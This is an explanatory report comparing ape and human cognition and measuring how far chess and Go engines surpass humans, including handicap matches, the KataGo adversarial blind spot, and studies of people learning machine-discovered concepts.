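In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a chimpanzee had beaten people on a memory task. Numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, the researchers tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young against nine university students. When five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, well above any of the students. Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

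But Ayumu had practiced for many sessions and the students had not practiced at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched him. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, recounts that another team then trained two students who did better than Ayumu.

Ayumu may still have an unusual talent for taking in a crowded screen at a glance. Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge* turned the task into an online game with about 170 players. On five numerals, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score, although their version was easier because it never skipped a number. On nine numerals, the best player got only 18% of trials right, whereas chimpanzees have reportedly managed about 80% with eight.

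Humans generally do better on other memory tests. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and puts chimpanzees' working memory at one to three items, about the same as a four- or five-year-old child's, compared with five to nine for adult humans. The estimate for chimpanzees may be too low. In a task described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one remembered more than seven.

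Comparisons between AI and people can have the same flaw as the 2007 comparison. If a model has trained on thousands of similar problems and the person has seen none, the result partly measures practice.

### A new kind of reasoning

Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that he was wrong. They believe that humans are far better than any other animal at reasoning about relations between relations. To understand that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, for example, you have to notice that the two relationships match even though dogs and birds look different. They think that this ability affects nearly every kind of thought, and that neither language nor culture can fully explain it.

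Apes often fail tests of such reasoning, and so do children under five. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, point to exceptions. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" pass some of the tests, and crows and their relatives pass simple versions. Studies from 2025 found more overlap in related abilities. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one call changes the meaning of another. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues found that chimpanzees looking for food changed their minds when new evidence was stronger and kept their first choice when it was weaker. None of this comes close to algebra, but it makes it less likely that other animals completely lack the human ability.

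If Penn and colleagues are right, humans might lack some further kind of reasoning, and an AI that acquired it could jump ahead. Such a jump would be hard to predict from growth in computing power. But there may be no further kind to acquire, because humans have already crossed the last threshold, as Deutsch believes.

### More capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that humans needed no new mental part. In their view, human brains can store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning, and this difference in degree produced differences in kind. They cite large differences on simple tasks:

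- **Finding the odd one out of three objects:** To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 trials and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed about 203, and six-year-olds 96.
- **Remembering pictures:** People can learn more than 2,500 in five hours. Baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.
- **Using language:** Researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of language and then tested both for nine months. The child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but had trouble with requests involving two objects, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

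A small increase in memory can make new patterns visible. Suppose a light flashes red, blue, red, blue. The repetition isn't apparent until the fourth flash, so an animal that can remember only three flashes can't notice it. Analogies like the one about the doghouse also have four parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that between the ages of three and five, children become able to relate four items, and that other primates rarely develop this ability.

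Computer science has exact versions of this idea. To check that a row of a's is followed by equally many b's, a program has to keep count, and longer rows take more memory to count. A program with a fixed amount of memory will fail on long enough rows, however much time it has. More generally, a computer with enough extra memory can solve problems that it couldn't solve before. But a fixed limit of this kind describes apes better than people who can write things down, because writing adds memory.

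Children's faster learning in these comparisons may partly reflect culture, because a four-year-old has already spent years learning from adults and has words for "same" and "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi also acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

On their account, AI's advantage should grow with its capacity, smoothly on some tasks and in jumps on others. They see both patterns in neural networks, which improve steadily on many tasks as they get bigger but show little ability on others until they are very large. They don't show that there is another threshold after four items, or identify one.

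An AI could also be well behind people on one measure of capacity and well ahead on another. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while leading language models train on more than ten trillion. These models need far more examples than children do to learn language, yet they can prove theorems that most adults can't follow.

### Learning from others

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from culture, through people sharing information across communities and generations. He and Michael Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2024) that this sharing matters more than innate brainpower. For example, one person might find a better way to make rope and another a better knot, and their grandchildren would start out knowing both.

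The copying task supports this view, since children scored 86% and chimpanzees 10%. In another experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two steps of a puzzle box by watching, but only three- and four-year-old children copied all three.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that copying also takes capacity, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. Apes also fall short of children even when people give them more social contact than usual. The two explanations are compatible. A larger capacity may have allowed knowledge to build up, and that knowledge may then have led to most of what humans went on to achieve. This would explain why human achievements grew so much over the last 10,000 years while brains hardly changed.

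If culture is the main cause of the gap between apes and humans, the advantage should go to whoever accumulates knowledge best, and that may soon be AI. Someone who read eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words, a tiny fraction of what a model is trained on. Copies of a model can also share skills exactly. But people could learn what an AI discovers, as they learned calculus, if someone explains it well.

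*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues from the importance of culture that human evolution is a bad guide to AI training. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Humans gained enormously once they began to pass on what they had learned. AI systems train on that inherited knowledge from the start, so they can't repeat that gain. But they might make a similar one, because much of what a model works out during one task disappears when the task ends. Models that kept and shared all of it could improve quickly.

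### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018, Paul Christiano made another argument against a sudden leap. Richard Ngo, who quotes it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". Evolution favored chimpanzees that survived and had offspring, and skill at science or technology did very little to help with either. Simple changes that would have greatly improved such skills could therefore go unused for millions of years. Among human ancestors, shared skills began to matter for survival, so evolution started to favor them and progress was fast.

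AI developers, by contrast, have wanted useful systems all along. They will probably adopt simple improvements as they find them, so a useful but limited AI should appear well before a very powerful one. One commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* stressed that this only requires developers to keep judging AI by how useful it is, not to be better at optimizing than evolution.

Ngo asked whether developers will pursue every simple and powerful change. They may miss some. Training models to reason at length before answering seems obvious now, but OpenAI did not release its first such model until 2024. Overlooked ideas could still cause jumps, though probably smaller ones than evolution's, because thousands of researchers are looking for such ideas.

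Christiano's argument is about how suddenly AI will improve, and it sets no limit on how much AI can improve. If anything, it suggests that AI could become much more capable than humans. Evolution spent little time selecting for scientific ability, and people began doing science soon after they became capable of it, so it would be surprising if they were already close to the best possible at it. Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization.

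### One species pulling ahead

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that one mind can have a qualitative advantage over another made of similar parts, but not how often an increase in brainpower produces one. Any species able to ask how often this happens has already gained such an advantage, so it would know of at least one case even if such cases were rare.

Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that the gap between apes and humans looks more like a single leap than it was, because all our closest relatives have died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, there might be a fairly smooth series from apes to humans. This is a reason to doubt that AI will make a sudden jump, but the gap could still become large, since apes and humans would be far apart even with the species between them alive.

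With only one case, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, nobody can tell whether ability keeps rising beyond the human level or flattens out just above it. Either curve could pass through the points for both species.

People can also follow AI's work better than chimpanzees can follow ours. A chimpanzee can't find, check or understand a proof in algebra, and wouldn't know that there was a question. People can check many of the proofs AI finds and learn the ideas in some of them. The ape analogy would fit better if AI systems developed a whole subject whose questions people could not understand.

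## Chess and Go: how far ahead machines are

Chess and Go can show whether ability at those two games flattens out just above the human level, which comparing apes with humans can't. Machines passed the best chess players between 1997 and about 2005 and the best Go players in 2016, and developers have kept improving the machines since.

### What a rating gap predicts

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that chess organizations use to rate players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A and B are the two players' ratings, A's expected score per game is:

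1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If A leads by 400 rating points, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If A leads by 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Each further 400 rating points divides the weaker player's expected score by about ten. The formula predicts only the total score, so 91% could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. In practice, weaker players do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

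Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a group would change no prediction. For the same reason, as the free chess site Lichess warns its users, ratings only compare players within one pool. The best humans belong to the pool of FIDE, the international chess federation, where Magnus Carlsen led in December 2026 with 2804. The best engines, as chess programs are called, belong to pools where engines play only each other. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612, while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 on one list and 4093 on another. The last two lists use unusual starting positions. This is what each figure would imply if its scale matched FIDE's:

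| Engine list | Stockfish 18 | Lead over Carlsen | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3612 | 808 | 0.95% |
| 324 starting positions | 3829 | 1,025 | 0.27% |
| Fischer random (shuffled pieces) | 4093 | 1,289 | 0.06% |

Carlsen would score one point in about 100 games according to the first list and one in about 1,700 according to the last. None of these predictions deserves much trust, because players from the different rating pools have hardly ever played each other.

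The scales may also differ in how far apart they place players. Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that rates engines through its own matches, put some of them on Lichess to compare the two scales. In a rough fit, a 1,000-point gap on the project's scale corresponded to about 550 points on Lichess. The project says that the scales are not directly comparable, and the fit may not hold for the strongest engines. The mismatch can be much larger for individual engines. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, posting as lkaufman (2022) in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, came across an engine rated 1009 on an engine list and reportedly 2050 on Lichess, and wondered whether both ratings could be genuine.

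### From amateur to champion

In 1967 Mac Hack VI became the first program to play in human tournaments, with a rating of about 1500, the level of an average club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Machines therefore went from amateur to champion level at a little over 40 rating points a year. For the matches in the table below, the lead is the rating gap at which Elo's formula predicts the match score. The 2023 figure uses *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), where a version of Leela Chess Zero was the first program to pass 3600.

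| Year | Result | Machine's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov 4, Deep Blue 2 | −120 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue 3½, Kasparov 2½ | 58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 4, Vladimir Kramnik 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra 5½, Michael Adams ½ | 417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 4, Kramnik 2 | 120 |
| 2023 | Leela 3610, Carlsen 2853 | 757, if the scales match |
| 2026 | Stockfish 18 at 3612 to 4093, Carlsen 2804 | 808 to 1,289, if the scales match |

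The match figures are very rough. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, he would have won the match. After 2006 the top players largely stopped playing engines on even terms, so estimates of later gaps have to come from engine rating lists.

Go programs stayed weak for much longer than chess programs, then improved faster. In 2008, the program MoGo beat a professional with a huge handicap of nine extra stones. Less than eight years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one with no handicap.

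A single program can be trained in far less time than either climb took. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves and overtook the Stockfish of the time after four hours of playing chess against itself on thousands of specialized chips. Developers needed decades to find a method that could do this. A forecast based on the thirty years of progress would be very different from one based on the four hours of training.

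### Giving grandmasters a knight

Handicap games can measure the gap between engines and humans without relying on engine rating lists. If an engine starts without a knight and still scores 50% against a grandmaster, the gap between them is worth a knight. Grandmasters normally expect to win easily with an extra knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), the engine Komodo Dragon had won only 3 of 21 games in three matches against grandmasters at these odds, with 8 draws and 10 losses.

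Leela's developers then trained versions for handicap games, and the results changed quickly. The times in the table are the minutes each player has for the game plus the seconds added per move.

| Opponent | Engine starts without | Time | Engine–human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | A knight | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | A knight | Classical, or several hours a game | 3½–4½ |
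| Fabiano Caruana, then world no. 2 | A knight | 3 + 2 | 8½–½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura, now world no. 3 | A knight | Blitz, or a few minutes a game | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 + 2 | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players, nine of them with master titles | A rook | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |

The Benjamin and Caruana scores come from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), and Nakamura's from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help him more than it did.

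Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the games that the 17 players played against Leela in November 2025. They usually lost because Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually overlooked something. Nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, by Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match an engine's.

In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international masters, the rank below grandmaster, played it with three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so players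 often had to finish the game with almost no time left.

All these results depend heavily on the time allowed. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost six and drew four of his ten blitz games at knight odds, but won one and drew three of his other four games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The Jerusalem games allow a rougher comparison at rook odds. Leela had a performance rating of 2321 there, compared with 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so only the humans had extra time in the longer games, and that time lowered Leela's performance rating by almost 600 points.

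Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight. The knight estimate is based on very few games. Blass (2025) thought top players would still beat Leela in classical games if they had an extra knight, but members of Leela's team expected Leela to eventually beat top players even when it starts without a rook.

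The machines' lead in these games is only partly qualitative by this report's definition, because people can close much of the gap when given more time. It is less clear how much extra time would help from an even start. A grandmaster with a week for each move would probably draw some games, but there is little modern evidence because correspondence players now use engines.

In handicap games, engines also benefit from moves that people find hard to answer. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, links an earlier knight-odds match to Leela's "contempt" setting, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this approach with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random cannot be exploited, but it only breaks even against someone who always picks rock. Always picking paper beats that person but loses to anyone who notices. Similarly,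 Leela's handicap versions play some moves that a perfect opponent would punish.

Kaufman denies that this is just trickery. The bots avoid exchanging pieces, for example, and he points out that a side that is one piece down is better off with eight against nine than with four against five, whoever the opponent is. Still, a perfect player with an extra knight would win every game. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how often people make mistakes as well as on how well the engine plays.

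### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. By long tradition, a weaker player may be given a handicap of two or more stones already in place at the start.

In January 2018, the Tencent program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, a two-stone handicap and won in 77 moves. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won one and lost one with a two-stone handicap, partly offset by a points bonus for HanDol, and lost the game without a handicap. Measured by handicap, the best programs were about two stones ahead of the best players at the time.

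Long before AlphaGo, professionals guessed how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player, or "the god of Go", and usually said three or four. In one popular version, a professional would take three stones for an ordinary game but insist on four if his life depended on it. If that guess was right, two stones is already at least half the largest possible gap. But the professionals were guessing about an opponent far stronger than any they had met. The Japanese champion Hideyuki Fujisawa was more modest, saying that if the god of Go knew 100, he himself knew five or six at most.

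His remark and the guess about stones may both be right, since a small handicap can make up for a large gap in knowledge. A player who starts far enough ahead can choose simple, safe moves without having to understand complicated ones.

### How close the best engines are to perfect play

Chess has a ceiling because a good enough defender can draw. Almost all experts believe that perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. This limits how far even a perfect player could pull ahead in Elo:

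1. Suppose an engine never loses when it has the white pieces, which move first.
2. Against a perfect player, it then scores at least half a point in each game as White.
3. Even if it loses every game as Black, it scores 25% overall.
4. By Elo's formula, a 25% score means a deficit of 191 points.

A perfect player could therefore be rated at most 191 points above such an engine. Today's best engines rarely lose with either color from the normal starting position, so the real gap on this measure is probably much smaller.

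Draws between engines are so common that organizers often start games from a position that favors one side and have each engine play both sides. The Top Chess Engine Championship does this in its 100-game finals. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026) reports that Stockfish beat the engine Reckless 59 to 41 in April 2026, which corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. In the previous eleven finals, the loser always scored between 40½ and 48. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% of the 243,600 fast games were drawn, even though the engines were not all equally strong.

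The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated the rating of perfect play by using an engine to measure how much players at each rating lose through inaccurate moves, then extending the trend to the rating at which the losses would reach zero. His estimate was about 3600 on the human scale, roughly 800 points above Carlsen. It assumes that the trend stays linear far beyond human ratings and that the engine's evaluations are close to perfect.

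Engines may still have much to learn about chess even if their ratings reach a ceiling. Many weak moves still leave a position drawn, so two engines can differ a lot in their understanding and still draw nearly every game. A handicap reveals some of that difference, because the side with fewer pieces can't rely on safe moves.

Go usually has no draws, because one player receives a bonus that includes half a point. A slightly better player can therefore keep winning at levels of play where chess games would all be drawn. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Kevin Kelly asked what evidence there is that humans are not already near the top of what intelligence can do. For Go, that result is good evidence. People had studied the game for more than 2,000 years, yet within two years of the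 Lee Sedol match a program was far stronger than the best of them.

### Does the play differ in kind?

The most famous machine move in chess or Go is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but they traditionally believed that on the fifth it gave the opponent too much secure territory along the side. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game. Its network, trained on human games, had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move.

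Professionals later saw the point of the move, which worked with AlphaGo's stones elsewhere on the board. People were unlikely to find the idea, but they could follow it. In the fourth game, Lee played a move (move 78) that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match whose results were published in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. It surprised people by often giving up a pawn or a piece with no immediate prospect of winning it back. Many moves later, the opponent's king would be exposed, or one of the opponent's pieces would have nowhere useful to go. Earlier engines tended to count material and capture whatever was offered.

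Kasparov was delighted and compared AlphaZero's style with his own. Mikhail Tal, world champion in 1960, had also made famous sacrifices that he could not fully calculate. AlphaZero was much better at judging when such sacrifices would work, but people already knew the idea.

The number of positions that each player examines reveals a bigger difference.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
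|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million | 36 billion |
| Stockfish in the AlphaZero match | 60 million | 11 billion |
| AlphaZero (2018) | 60,000 | 11 million |
| Human grandmaster | Two or three at most | About 500 |

AlphaZero played far better than Deep Blue while examining about one 3,000th as many positions, because its neural network was much better at judging which moves were worth examining. This selectivity made it more like a grandmaster than Deep Blue was. But AlphaZero still examined about 20,000 times as many positions as a person can, so we can't tell how much of its lead over human players came from better judgment.

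In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind removed the search almost entirely. They trained a network to estimate the value of each legal move, using 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. The network chose moves without looking further ahead and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. A network can therefore match very strong players in fast games without searching, although this one learned from an engine that searches.

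Endgames with only a few pieces come closest to chess that people cannot understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces by starting from checkmates and working backwards. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which one side can force a win but needs 243 moves to reach a decisive capture. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé looked through the moves and found them incomprehensible. He thought a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

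A computer can find the 243 moves, and anyone with the right software can check them, but nobody has turned them into a plan that a person could learn. There may be no such plan, because the moves may follow from millions of small facts with no shorter explanation. In that case, a more intelligent mind could understand them better only by remembering more.

### Blind spots

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the second program.

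The attack works like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

A reasonably good human player would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without help from a computer. When researchers tested three defenses in 2024, newly trained attackers still beat all three.

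KataGo is far better than any human in almost every position that comes up in normal games, but it has a serious weakness with rings of this kind. They are rare, and its training evidently did not teach it a rule that works for all of them. A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the reason to an unfamiliar shape. This is evidence that KataGo thinks differently from people.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because no four numbers can place every player above the one it beats.

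The blind spot also shows how hard it can be for people to find a machine's weaknesses. Strong players had faced programs like KataGo for years without learning to exploit it reliably. A computer search found it, and people could use it as soon as someone explained it.

Chess has a milder version of the problem. A player in Kaufman's thread, with a Lichess rating of about 2080, played 14 blitz games against the bot that gives rook odds. He blocked the center with pawns and then moved his king back and forth, in one game for most of 125 moves, while the bot failed to find a way through. He drew five games and lost nine. Nakamura also drew five of his 14 games, and won two. These draws are weak evidence of how engines play on even terms, because a bot that is a rook down often has good reason to accept a draw.

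### What games leave out

Chess and Go suit machines unusually well because the rules never change, both players can see the whole position, and a program can practice as much as its developers can afford.

AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in training. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Each of AlphaZero's games also ended quickly with a clear result, so the program could learn which choices had worked. A drug trial takes years, so researchers can't repeat it millions of times to find the best treatment plan.

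Machines can beat people even when some information is hidden. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. But poker has fixed rules and a score that a computer can calculate immediately. Someone who negotiates a treaty or studies a new disease has neither, and may discover halfway through that they were working on the wrong problem.

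Games also come with a goal, so Lee and AlphaGo never had to decide what would count as winning. Mathematics is more like a game than most intellectual work is, because a computer can check a formal proof against fixed rules, but someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

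## Experiments in teaching people machine ideas and pairing them with machines

Once a machine is ahead, people can try to catch up by learning its ideas or by working with it. People learned calculus from lessons written by its inventors and their followers. But AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, stores its knowledge as numbers in a neural network, so people have to extract its ideas before they can teach them.

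### Getting ideas out of AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many concepts familiar to chess players could be read from the numbers AlphaZero computes internally, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players did not have.

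When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers that mattered most here. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a set of weights on one of these lists, with as many weights as possible equal to zero. Their method has five steps:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that are 75 Elo points apart, and keep the positions where they prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
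2. In each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected.
3. Find the simplest set of weights that gives the chosen line a higher total at every step. Suppose each position produced only three numbers: (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1) in the chosen line, and (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 1) in the rejected one. Only the second number is higher both times, so all the weight goes on that.
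4. Test whether the concept is teachable. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trains on some of these positions and takes a test on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Test whether the concept is new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce the weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games do. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

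Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived. Nobody had to guess beforehand what they might mean in chess terms.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The players got no labels or explanations in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

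| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player 44% after study, which would be 7 of 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first made a threat with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, and then moved it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. But Schut and colleagues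 could not say exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common, so people may have begun to use an idea that nobody can put into words.

With only four players, luck could explain part of the improvement. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the chance variation) of 0.12. That looks too small, because those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If the true standard error is close to 0.3, the gain would still pass the usual statistical test, but by a smaller margin.

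The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might simply start to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unusual moves anyway. When the researchers trained the weaker program, they compared the concept's positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the program learned more from the concept's positions. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have provided the same check for people.

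### Ideas the method would miss

The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had been able to learn from a small set of examples. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar or useful in only one position, but ideas too complicated for the program to learn this way would have been rejected too. The method also searches only for simple weighted sums, and for one concept at a time, whereas a plan may depend on several. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it can't show what share of them people can learn.

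Results from another network suggest that the share could be small. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the center, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that the test can't detect.

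### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo chose its own alternative and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The quality score of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

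To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that created a sequence no earlier game in their database had followed. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a new sequence at move 10 scores 50 and one at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available the following year. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, so novel moves went from scoring 0.6 points below ordinary ones to 0.1 below.

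A player whose moves are each 0.6 percentage points better than those of an opponent playing at the old standard would gain about 18 points over the first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. That would raise the player's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68%.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found an improvement after the first public release of a strong Go program. The best evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from South Korea, where some professionals were doing military service when the new programs appeared. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) recount in *Computers and chess masters* that these players had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while those with access did.

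### Copying or understanding?

Players could have improved by memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players got better at replying to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
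- Adding 600,000 moves from AI games to the database hardly changed the rise in novelty, so players were not just repeating AI games that they had studied.

These tests make it unlikely that players were reciting whole openings, but they don't rule out copying on a smaller scale. A player can use a memorized corner sequence even when the whole-board position is new, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice or another program's first. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from memory. The study also covers only the first 60 moves, while professional games last more than 200 on average.

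*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study, used the release dates of Go programs to separate copying from understanding. AlphaGo showed people only its moves. From October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero also showed the estimated chance of winning and how they would answer any alternative move. The study analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that players improved after the free programs came out, but not meaningfully after AlphaGo. This suggests that seeing a program's reasons helps more than seeing its moves. Unlike AlphaGo, however, the free programs also let players practice on any position whenever they liked, and the extra practice may have helped too.

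Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening and measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Two groups of stones are linked, for example, if an extra stone placed at random tends to change the prospects of both. Since AlphaGo, professional games have had more of these links, which makes them more like games between engines. People have learned to enter complicated positions, but in even games their errors still rise steadily as fights accumulate, while engines make few errors throughout.

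It is hard to attribute the whole change to AI, because the links began to increase around 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. But Cerioli and colleagues point out that the increase began soon after the programs' first big improvements.

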